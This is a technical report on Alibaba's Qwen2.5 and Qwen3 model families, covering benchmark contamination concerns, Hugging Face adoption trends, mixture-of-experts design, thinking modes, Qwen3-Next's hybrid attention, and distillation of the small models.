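These results come from the Qwen team, which tested both its own models and its competitors'. They probably contain at least one copying error, because Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have identical scores on two programming tests, 68.9 on one and 74.9 on the other.

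Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on the MATH benchmark than Llama 3.1 405B, which might mean that it had seen some of the problems in training. The team had tried to prevent this by removing any training text that shared at least 13 tokens with a test question in the same order, if those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two texts. For a 50-token question, a longer passage was removed only if it shared at least 30 tokens. A reworded version of the question could share fewer and stay in the training data.

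*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, even when the model was rewarded at random or for wrong answers instead of correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse under the same training. The paper attributes the difference to test problems in Qwen's training data.

The rise alone does not prove this. The researchers note that a mismatch in question format probably made the starting score too low, so some of the gain may only reflect adaptation to the format. They also tested the mathematics model, not the general Qwen2.5-7B, but the general models learned from the mathematics model's data, so the doubt extends to them. The general models' MATH scores are weaker evidence than their lead in programming.

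An outside comparison confirms that the largest model was strong for its time. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and its *Qwen2.5-72B* lists the model at 127 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024. The Qwen model ranked sixth of 75 models at its release. It now shares 173rd place among 248, and the best model has 173 points.

### Why Qwen2.5 counts as the turning point

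Lambert and Brand call the release a "pivotal moment" in Qwen's rise. Their main evidence is Qwen's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face. They count only those with more than five downloads and exclude conversions to formats for personal computers.

Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024. Meta's peaked at 44% that August, the month before Qwen2.5 came out. Qwen then took share from both Llama and Mistral, held at least 40% from May 2025 and reached 69% in February 2026, when Meta's had fallen to 11%. Cumulative downloads shifted much later, with Llama still leading in early 2025 and Qwen passing it at the end of that summer.

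This order makes sense, since derivatives show what developers are choosing for new projects, while cumulative downloads include those from earlier years. Derivatives also generate downloads. Many are adapters, small files that contain only the changes to a model. To run one, a user also needs the original model, which the software usually downloads from Hugging Face.

It is not certain when Qwen took the lead. Lambert and Brand also write that Qwen became the leading base model as early as June 2024, before Qwen2.5 existed, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam. Alibaba Cloud said in its announcement that many developers had already built on Qwen2. Elsewhere in their report, Lambert and Brand link China's lead in usage to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and to Qwen3, all released between December 2024 and April 2025. Meta released Llama 4 in the same month as Qwen3, and Llama's growth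 stalled afterwards.

The data support only the claim that Qwen2.5 began the shift among developers who build on open models, and that Qwen3 and Meta's difficulties made it larger. The timing cannot prove that the models' quality caused the shift, but Qwen2.5 did offer these developers a strong base model at every common size just before they started to switch.

### Why developers kept downloading it

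Qwen2.5 remained popular long after Alibaba had replaced it. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each size class up to 23 May 2026, and their lists include the instruct versions of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes, which together had about 508 million downloads. By that date, Qwen3 had been out for a year and Qwen3.5 for three months.

All-time totals don't show when people downloaded a model, but an earlier figure gives some idea. At the start of September 2025, the entire Qwen family had 325 million downloads. This implies that at least 180 million of the 508 million came later, more than four months after the release of Qwen3. The true number should be higher, because the family total also included many other models. However, the two figures may not be fully comparable, because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the earlier one and may not have done so for the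 later one.

Old models dominate Hugging Face downloads in general. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's summer report, reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models is from 2026 and 13 date from 2022. The most likely reason is that software requests a model by its exact name. A program that loads Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct keeps loading it instead of Qwen3 until someone edits the program, and it may add to the download count every time it starts.

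Developers also have good reasons not to switch models. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so a company would have to repeat its tests. Developers would have to retrain any adapters, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. If the old model works well enough, a newer one's higher score on a difficult exam is little reason to switch.

Researchers also tend to keep using a popular starting model because they test a new training method by comparing it with earlier methods on the same model. If they changed the model too, they could not tell which change had produced the improvement. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used a Qwen2.5 model because it was repeating an earlier experiment. *Honesty Is a Race*, a reinforcement-learning paper from November 2026, still cites the Qwen2.5 report, although a citation doesn't prove that its experiments used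 the model.

But research can explain only a small part of the total. If 5,000 projects each loaded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 times, they would add 5 million downloads, compared with the model's total of nearly 134 million. Tutorials could have a larger effect, because readers copy the example code, including the model name, and may later build it into their own products. Hugging Face's count does not show why a program requests a file, so any estimate of the tutorials' share is a guess. Automated systems with a fixed model name remain the best explanation for download counts this large, particularly for the small models.

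New projects also contributed. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so launches of new models were not the only cause. That figure covers all Qwen generations and doesn't show how many developers still started from Qwen2.5.

People also kept using Llama out of habit. Interconnects found that Llama models were still the most downloaded Western models in late 2025, although Meta no longer updated them. Fixed names and old code can therefore explain why Qwen2.5 kept its users, but not why they switched from Llama.

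## Qwen3: reasoning on demand and mixture-of-experts models

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025, seven months after Qwen2.5. It published the weights of six dense models and two mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, this time all under Apache 2.0. Users could set any of the eight to answer directly or to write out its reasoning first. The layer counts and context windows below come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the memory figures are estimates based on the parameter counts.

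| Model | Layers | Context window (tokens) | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28 | 32,768 | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 1.7B | 28 | 32,768 | 3.4 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 4B | 36 | 131,072 | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 8B | 36 | 131,072 | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 14B | 40 | 131,072 | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| 32B | 64 | 131,072 | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| 30B-A3B | 48 | 131,072 | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 235B-A22B | 94 | 131,072 | 470 GB | 118 GB |

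Qwen3 has no 72B model. In the team's tests, its 32B base model beat Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of 15 benchmarks. The older model stayed ahead on the other five, but the differences were at most 2.5 points. Four of those five test broad knowledge, and a larger model probably has more room to store facts.

Scout, the smaller of Meta's two Llama 4 models in the team's comparison, has 109 billion parameters and needs about 55 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Seven of the eight Qwen3 models fit on a 24 GB graphics card at that precision, so a developer with one such card could move to Qwen3 but not to Llama 4.

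The dense models keep most of Qwen2.5's design, but the team dropped the constant terms in the attention inputs and added QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, to keep training stable.

### How the MoE layers choose experts

As in Qwen2's MoE model, a small gating network (or router) in each layer scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. Each Qwen3 layer has 128 experts, twice as many as before, and again uses eight per token.

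Each layer has its own router, which selects from that layer's 128 experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 384 of its 6,144 experts for each token across its 48 layers. Unlike Qwen2's MoE model, it has no shared experts.

Eight of 128 experts is one sixteenth, yet the model uses a tenth of its parameters per token, because every token also passes through the attention layers and vocabulary tables. The rounded sizes in the name imply about 28.8 billion parameters in the experts and 1.2 billion elsewhere:

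1.2 + 28.8 / 16 = 3.0 billion active parameters

A router without constraints tends to favour a few experts. These receive more training than the rest and soon dominate the layer, so most of the other parameters go to waste. Uneven use also slows the work down, because engineers spread the experts over many processors and the busiest one holds up the others. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, describe the usual remedy, a penalty added to the model's prediction error during training:

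LBL = N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

*N* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* the share of tokens that the router sends to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* the average probability it gives that expert. If a router picks one of four experts for each token and uses them equally, every *f* and *P* is 0.25 and the penalty is 4 × (4 × 0.25²) = 1. If it sends every token to the first expert with an average probability of 0.7, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training lowers the penalty by making the router less likely to choose overused experts.

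The penalty depends on which tokens the engineers count together. Most training software calculated it separately for each micro-batch, the handful of texts that one group of processors handles at a time, and these texts often come from a single field. Suppose one micro-batch contains only code and uses experts 1 and 2 equally, while another contains only novels and uses experts 3 and 4 equally. Each has a penalty of 4 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, so training pushes the router to spread code over all four experts. The two micro-batches together use every expert equally, so counting them together gives a penalty of 1 and lets the experts specialise.

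Qwen3 uses this second method, called global-batch balancing. The processors only need to exchange one count per expert, and Qiu and colleagues report that this adds less than 3% to the time. In their test on a 43B model with 6.6B active parameters, counting over 128 texts instead of eight raised the MMLU score from 55.0 to 57.3 and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 42.1 to 46.3. Many experts handled more than 20% of the mathematics tokens with the new method, whereas no expert had handled more than 15% of the tokens in any field they examined with the old one.

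Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the gain came only from counting more tokens. When they counted just a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, a small test model did almost as well as with the full count. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the variety of the texts.

### Comparing 30B-A3B with the dense 32B

Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B take up almost the same amount of memory but differ greatly in how much computation they do per token. Each parameter a model uses for a token takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which gives the second row of this table.

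| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters at 4 bits | 30 × 0.5 = 15 GB | 32 × 0.5 = 16 GB |
| Calculations per token | 2 × 3 = 6 billion | 2 × 32 = 64 billion |
| Stored attention values for 32,768 tokens | 3.2 GB | 8.6 GB |

The last row follows from the architecture. For each token of context, every layer stores two vectors of 128 numbers per key-value head, at two bytes per number. The MoE model has 48 layers with four key-value heads each, and the dense model has 64 layers with eight each.

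On a personal computer, generation speed is usually limited by how fast the processor can read parameters from memory. Suppose a laptop reads 100 GB per second. With 4-bit parameters, it has to read about 1.5 GB per token for the MoE model, so it can generate at most 67 tokens per second. For the dense model, it has to read all 16 GB and can generate at most six. This advantage shrinks on a server that handles many requests at once, because different tokens use different experts and the server ends up reading most of them, but the MoE model still requires fewer calculations per token.

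The MoE model gives up some accuracy in return. The 30B-A3B base model scored 81.4 on MMLU and 61.5 on MMLU-Pro, against 83.6 and 65.5 for the 32B base model. Its scores are closer to the dense 14B model's, which needs half the memory. Someone with a fast graphics card but little memory would therefore do better with the 14B.

The flagship, 235B-A22B, needs at least six 80 GB data-centre GPUs at 16 bits, not counting memory for context. Its base model outscored DeepSeek-V3's, which has almost three times as many parameters, on 14 of the Qwen team's 15 tests.

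### Pretraining on 36 trillion tokens

The Qwen team doubled the training data from 18 trillion to 36 trillion tokens and covered 119 languages and dialects. Much of the new text came from PDF-like documents. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, extracted the text and Qwen2.5 cleaned it up, which added trillions of tokens that ordinary web collection had missed. The team also used Qwen2.5's general, mathematics and coding models to generate trillions more tokens of textbooks, question-answer pairs and code.

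The team also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. The labels let it set the training mixture text by text, whereas other developers usually set it by source, such as a web crawl or a book collection. The team tested different mixtures on small models first.

Pretraining had three stages:

- **General stage:** more than 30 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, for language and general knowledge.
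- **Reasoning stage:** about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. The team reduced the learning rate faster in this stage.
- **Long-context stage:** hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768. Three quarters of this material consisted of texts longer than 16,384 tokens.

The team then extended the context window fourfold with the same techniques it had used for Qwen2.5. On RULER, which tests models on long texts, the 8B model scored 77.4 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 55.1 for Qwen2.5-7B.

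Splitting the run this way puts the best material at the end, after the model has learned the language. It also saves computation, since attention requires more of it on long sequences, and these make up only a small fraction of the training tokens. The team did not publish a comparison with a single-stage run.

### QwQ-32B, the separate reasoning model

Before Qwen3, users who wanted a Qwen model that reasons at length had to use QwQ, short for Qwen-with-Questions. VentureBeat describes it as Alibaba's answer to o1, the model OpenAI used to introduce long written reasoning in 2024. A first version of QwQ appeared in November 2024. The finished QwQ-32B followed on 5 March 2025, according to programmer Simon Willison's *QwQ-32B* (2025). It was released under the Apache 2.0 license.

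In reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, the Qwen team used automatic checks instead of a reward model. A program checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and a server ran the generated code against tests, according to *QwQ* (2025), a repost of the team's announcement. These checks don't show whether the reasoning is sound, but they are much harder to fool than a model that scores how convincing an answer looks.

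The team described QwQ-32B as comparable to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. In the later Qwen3 tests, QwQ-32B scored 79.5 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), close to DeepSeek-R1's 79.8. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 65.6, compared with 71.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without this training, scored 18.8 on AIME.

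QwQ wrote out long reasoning even for simple requests. A company that also wanted quick answers had to run a second model alongside it. At 4 bits, two 32B models need 32 GB, which is too much for one 24 GB card. Qwen3 can reason at length or answer quickly with the same set of parameters.

### The four stages of post-training

Only the 235B-A22B and 32B models went through the full post-training. The team trained the six smaller ones mainly by distillation from these two.

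The first stage taught the models to write long reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science whose answers it could check. It used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to filter out questions that were hard to verify or that the model could answer without reasoning. QwQ-32B then generated several solutions to each remaining problem, and people assessed the answers where it kept failing. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, repetition, obvious guessing or a sudden change of language. It kept this training short so that the model would learn the general pattern of reasoning but could still develop better strategies later.

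The team then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same question. They used only 3,995 problems, all new to the model and as hard as possible while still being learnable. The 235B model's AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 within 170 training steps.

The third stage, thinking mode fusion, taught the model to also answer directly, without reasoning first. The team fine-tuned the reasoning model on a mixture of reasoning examples and direct answers. For the reasoning examples, the model solved the first-stage problems again and the team kept the good solutions, so that the new training wouldn't disturb what the model had already learned. The direct examples covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-playing. Their responses had the same format, with the reasoning section left empty.

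The final stage used reinforcement learning to train the model on more than 20 kinds of tasks, including following instructions, using tools and switching modes on request. Fixed rules scored the answers where possible. For other tasks, either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the answer against a reference, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored it.

The team tested the 32B model after each of the last three stages. These are its scores in thinking mode:

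| Test | After reasoning training | After fusion | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse (the team's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The finished model follows instructions and uses tools much better, but it lost 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in programming. The team suspects that training on many general tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss for the sake of versatility. Combining the modes may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two causes because the fusion stage introduced direct answers and general tasks at the same time. The mathematics loss, measured on AIME, is small, equivalent to less than one of the year's 30 problems.

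### Switching modes and limiting the reasoning

Qwen3 reasons by default. Developers can turn this off with the setting `enable_thinking=False`, which places an empty reasoning section at the start of the response so the model goes straight to the answer. If developers leave reasoning on, users can turn it off or back on by adding `/no_think` or `/think` to a message, and the most recent command applies. In an example from Qwen's launch post, a user asks how many r's are in "strawberries", asks the same about "blueberries" with `/no_think`, and then questions the answer with `/think`.

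The written commands work only because the model has learned to follow them. On the team's test of mode switching, the 32B model scored 88.7 after the fusion stage and 98.9 after the final stage. Even with thinking switched off, Qwen3-8B includes some reasoning in its answers, including words such as "wait" and "hmm".

Users can limit the length of the reasoning by setting a thinking budget, which is a maximum number of tokens. When the model reaches the limit, the software interrupts it and inserts a sentence stating that time is limited and that the solution must now follow from the reasoning so far. The model then writes its answer. The team never directly trained the model to answer from half-finished reasoning, but it could do so once it had learned to answer both with full reasoning and with none.

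The budget cuts off the model's reasoning after a set number of tokens. The model doesn't receive the limit in advance, so it can't use a shorter method when the budget is small. If a problem needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning and the budget is 4,000, the cutoff may come in the middle of a calculation.

The team tried different budgets with the 235B model on four tests in mathematics, programming and science. Scores rose smoothly as the budget grew, and the team expected further gains beyond 32,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, the model scored 40.1 without reasoning and 85.7 with a limit of 38,912 tokens for the whole response. Customers of Alibaba's cloud service could set a budget of up to 38,000 tokens, according to Alizila's *Alibaba Introduces Qwen3, Setting New Benchmark in Open-Source AI with Hybrid Reasoning*.

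Long reasoning makes the speed of MoE models more valuable. On the laptop in the earlier example, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least two and a half minutes with 30B-A3B and about 27 minutes with the dense 32B. A direct answer of 100 tokens would take 1.5 seconds with 30B-A3B and 16 seconds with the dense 32B.

### Scores by mode

The table compares the two modes in the team's tests of the three largest models. Each cell gives the thinking score, then the non-thinking score. Arena-Hard uses another model to judge answers to open-ended requests, and BFCL tests how well a model uses software tools.

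| Test | 235B-A22B | 32B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 / 24.7 | 72.9 / 20.2 | 70.9 / 21.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 / 35.3 | 65.7 / 31.3 | 62.6 / 29.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.1 / 62.9 | 68.4 / 54.6 | 65.8 / 54.8 |
| BFCL | 70.8 / 68.0 | 70.3 / 63.0 | 69.1 / 58.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 95.6 / 96.1 | 93.8 / 92.8 | 91.0 / 88.0 |
| IFEval | 83.4 / 83.2 | 85.0 / 83.2 | 86.5 / 83.7 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 86.0 / 90.6 | 83.5 / 85.6 | 75.0 / 79.2 |

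Reasoning more than triples the scores in competition mathematics and roughly doubles those in programming, although the team also used a less restrictive prompt for programming in thinking mode. It barely changes how well the models follow instructions. It lowers the scores on RULER, possibly because finding a fact in a long text takes little reasoning and the added reasoning text interferes. This is a good argument for letting users turn reasoning off, since a company that extracts names from contracts would otherwise pay for thousands of additional tokens and might get worse results.

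With thinking on, the flagship beat DeepSeek-R1 on 17 of 23 tests but trailed Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15. Both comparisons date from spring 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

### Why the July 2025 models separated the modes again

Less than three months after releasing Qwen3, the team stopped combining direct answers and reasoning in one model. On 21 July 2025 it published Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which only answers directly, and four days later Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which always reasons. By 6 August it had released matching pairs for 30B-A3B and 4B. In a post on X reported by VentureBeat, the team said that after talking with users "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode", and that training the two types of model separately would give the best quality.

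Junyang Lin, a former head of the Qwen team, writes in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the training data made it difficult to combine the two modes. Companies that rewrite, label or sort large amounts of text want short answers in a fixed format at low cost, but on hard problems a model should use many tokens and try several approaches. Unless developers balance the examples carefully, each mode takes on traits of the other, so the reasoning becomes bloated and the direct answers become less crisp and reliable. "We did not get everything right", Lin writes of the attempt. Many business customers also used only direct answers and gained nothing from a combined model.

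In *Latest open artifacts (#12)*, published the day after the first release, Lambert and Brand (2025) came to a similar conclusion: the convenience of running one model did not justify the difficulty of training a hybrid.

In Qwen's comparison, the new flagship's score in thinking mode rose from 71.1 to 81.1 on GPQA and from 82.8 to 84.4 on MMLU-Pro. Willison (2025) noted in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* that the new models' context window, usable without extension techniques, grew from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens.

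These gains don't show how much the separation itself helped. The team had spent three more months on training, and the new thinking models also reason for longer, which by itself raises scores on difficult tests. A fair test would require training one hybrid model and two separate models on the same data with the same amount of computation, but the team published no such comparison.

Other developers chose hybrid models instead. Lin says that Anthropic had already built one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1 took the same approach in 2025. Qwen returned to it with the Qwen3.5 models, in which users can again turn thinking on or off, according to *How to Turn Thinking Mode On or Off for Qwen3.5 Models* by Old Zhang's AI Learning. The original design was therefore probably sound in principle, but the first attempt required too many compromises in the data.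 Lin says the team had also wanted the model to judge how much reasoning a question needed, but Qwen3 left that decision to the user.

After the separation, developers who needed both modes had to download and store two models. Five of the eight sizes, including 0.6B, 8B and 32B, never got a 2507 version and remained hybrids, so both designs stayed in use.

### Qwen3-Next and the architecture of later generations

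In September 2025 the team released Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, again as separate Instruct and Thinking models. It has the same number of active parameters as 30B-A3B, but its new architecture changes both the attention and the experts.

Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons and doubles the memory needed for stored values. Qwen3-Next replaces attention in three of every four layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. These layers summarise the text so far in a fixed-size table, so the work per token stays the same however long the text is.

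For each new token, the layer computes a key *k*, which works like an address in the table, and a value *v* to store there. With *S* as the table, the update is:

e = v − (αS)ᵀk

S_new = αS + βkeᵀ

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content the layer keeps. The layer looks up what the table currently holds for the key, subtracts it from the new value to get the difference *e*, and adds a share β of that difference to the table. Suppose the table returns 3 for a key of length one, the new value is 5, α is 1 and β is 0.5. The difference is 2, so the layer adds 1 and the table then returns 4. Simpler kinds of linear attention would add the whole value, so the table would return 8, and entries with similar keys would keep accumulating.

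A table of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, so every fourth layer keeps full attention and can look up individual tokens exactly. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct* lists 48 layers in 12 blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Only a quarter of the layers therefore need memory that grows with the text.

The number of experts per layer rises from 128 to 512. Each token passes through ten of them, chosen by the router, and one shared expert, a feature that Qwen3 had dropped. The model was also trained to predict several tokens ahead. During generation, a small extra module proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. This is faster than generating them one at a time if most of the proposals are right.

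Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that the base model outperformed Qwen3-32B on most tests with 9.3% of its training computation. It had seen 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Active parameters times tokens would predict an even larger saving:

(3 × 15) / (32 × 36) = 3.9%

The difference is probably because the estimate leaves out some of the work in attention and routing, and because processors usually run very sparse models less efficiently. With more than 32,000 tokens of context, the model processed text over ten times as fast as Qwen3-32B. The improvement is less obvious for home users, because 80 billion parameters at 4 bits each need 40 GB and don't fit on a 24 GB card.

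A later experiment gives better evidence for the mixed attention. For *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team trained three 25B MoE models on the same 480 billion tokens. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 on nine tests. A second, in which three of every four layers attended only to the last 128 tokens, averaged 51.2, and the Gated DeltaNet version averaged 53.8. The Gated DeltaNet version did better than full attention on eight tests and slightly worse on one programming test. The experiment was small, with about a seventy-fifth of Qwen3's training data, and was run by the architecture's own developers, but it suggests that mixed attention can reduce computation without reducing accuracy.

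When Qwen3-Next was released, Alibaba Cloud said the team would refine its architecture for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, described in August 2026, still uses the same design, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Its main network has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active. Late in training, the team replaced the remaining full attention with a version that first selects the most relevant blocks of text and compares each new token only with those.

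## The small text models that are downloaded most

Three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track go to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The 7B to 9B class has the largest share, 33.8%, and the 1B to 5B class is a close second. Qwen holds 44% of the downloads below 10B, while DeepSeek leads above 250B with 47%.

Hugging Face's figures show an even larger share for small models. According to 华尔街见闻, its summer 2026 report found that models under 1B parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those above 100B for 1%. The analyst firm theCUBE Research gives the same shares. Hugging Face counts every kind of model, including the small embedding models and classifiers that Lambert and Brand leave out. One embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about three quarters as many as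 the whole Qwen family.

In February 2026, six Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 8B, including their quantized versions, had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Meta and DeepSeek, which are not in that comparison, together had about 38.4 million, judging by Lambert and Brand's total for all eight rivals. The six small models made up only about a fifth of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads that month. The rest were of Qwen2.5, the vision models, the larger Qwen3 models and the new Qwen3.5.

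### The leading text models in each size class

The table compares Qwen's most downloaded text model in each class with the leading model from another developer. The figures are lifetime totals up to 23 May 2026, from Lambert and Brand's lists.

| Size class | Qwen model | Downloads | Leading rival | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B | 108.0M | Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 36.5M |
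| 1–5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 175.0M | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct (Meta) | 68.6M |
| 7–9B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8M | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 152.4M |
| 10–50B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.6M | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 68.3M |
| 50–100B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 15.3M | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (Meta) | 21.6M |
| 100–250B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.4M | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 37.8M |
| Over 250B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (also takes images) | 3.8M | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8M |

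These totals date from four months after Alibaba's 700 million announcement, so the January ranking may have been different. The evidence closest to that date is less detailed. Interconnects found that in December 2025 five small Qwen3 models already had more downloads than the same six organisations together. Using data up to early February, Lambert (2026), in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, counted more than 1.4 billion of about 2 billion tracked downloads for models from 1B to 9B.

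Qwen's text models come first only in the two smallest classes. In every class from 7B up, the most downloaded model comes from another developer. Qwen's strength is in the number of models it has on the lists, with 15 of the 30 places below 10B, compared with seven for Meta and two for Google. Four of the 15 are vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which leads its class with 206.8 million downloads.

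In Lambert and Brand's list of models between 100B and 250B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone has more than twice as many downloads as the four Qwen models in the top ten combined. This suggests that they overstate Qwen's position when they write that the largest models are the only class in which it lacks a significant lead.

The download total for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct should also be read with some caution. According to Lambert, the model had 50.5 million downloads in its first 30 days, enough to raise the average for the leading models in its class nearly tenfold. Lambert and Brand's filtered data show only 97 million downloads for all Chinese models through February 2025. An automated system probably caused most of the early surge. The outlier filter may have removed these downloads from the family totals, but the model's own total appears to include them.

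### How the Qwen team trained the small Qwen3 models

The Qwen team trained the six smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 30B-A3B, by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model.

In the first phase, off-policy distillation, the teacher writes answers to many requests, some with reasoning and some without. The student then learns to predict these answers token by token, much as it did with ordinary text in pretraining. This teaches it basic reasoning and how to switch between the two modes.

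The weakness of this phase is that the student is trained only on the teacher's text. When it later solves a problem by itself, it may make a mistake the teacher would not have made, and it has had little training in continuing after such a mistake.

The second phase, on-policy distillation, addresses this by having the student write the answers. The teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, processes each answer and computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. For one position in the text, a common form is:

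D = Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) ), summed over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary

Here *q* is the student's probability for a token and *p* the teacher's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives each 0.5, while the teacher gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. D is then 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, D falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. (*Qwen3 Technical Report* does not specify the order of *q* and *p* in the team's version.)

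The comparison is simple because all Qwen3 models share one vocabulary. It also gives the student much more information than reinforcement learning does. For a 5,000-token solution, a program that checks the final answer returns only right or wrong, while the teacher returns a full set of probabilities at every position, so the student can learn which step went wrong.

The team tested the two methods on Qwen3-8B, starting both from the same model after off-policy distillation and using only mathematics and programming problems.

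| | After off-policy distillation | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on every test and took a tenth of the computing time. That figure excludes the time spent training the teacher model, so the method saves computing time only for a developer that already has a strong large model with a compatible vocabulary.

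The team also argues that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. It gave the model 64 attempts at each AIME problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning left this score unchanged at 90.0% for 2024 and 83.3% for 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. Each exam has 30 problems, so the gain is one problem per exam, which is too small to support a general conclusion.

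Post-training that takes less compute makes it easier to offer many sizes. Once the team had the two large models, it could add six smaller ones without repeating the four-stage post-training process for each, though every size still needed its own pretraining.

### What a 0.6B or 1.5B model can do

The next table shows the Qwen team's results for small instruct models answering without written reasoning, and includes Qwen3-8B for comparison. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam.

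| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 44.6 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 79.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 22.9 | 29.8 | 19.2 | 39.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 55.2 | 55.0 | 46.4 | 87.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 22.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 54.5 | 42.5 | 54.5 | 83.0 |
| BFCL (using tools) | 44.1 | 47.8 | 16.3 | 60.2 |
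| Creative Writing | 28.4 | 31.5 | 52.8 | 64.5 |

The two small Qwen models can do routine mathematics and call simple software tools, but they can hardly program. Neither scores much above 25% on GPQA, which is about what guessing would yield because each question has four possible answers. Qwen3-0.6B breaks an explicit instruction in almost half of the IFEval tasks, so a company could not rely on it to answer customers without supervision.

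Thinking mode helps Qwen3-0.6B with mathematics, raising its MATH-500 score to 77.6. It helps somewhat with programming, where the model scores 12.3, and little with scientific knowledge, where its GPQA score rises only to 27.9. Qwen3-1.7B, the next size up, is much stronger. In thinking mode, it scores 48.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 10.7 for the 0.6B model.

Even without reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B roughly matches Llama 3.1 8B, a model 13 times its size, on MATH-500 (55.2 to 54.8). This result is somewhat suspect because Qwen's earlier training data may have included MATH problems. Llama is well ahead on MMLU-Redux, 61.7 to 44.6.

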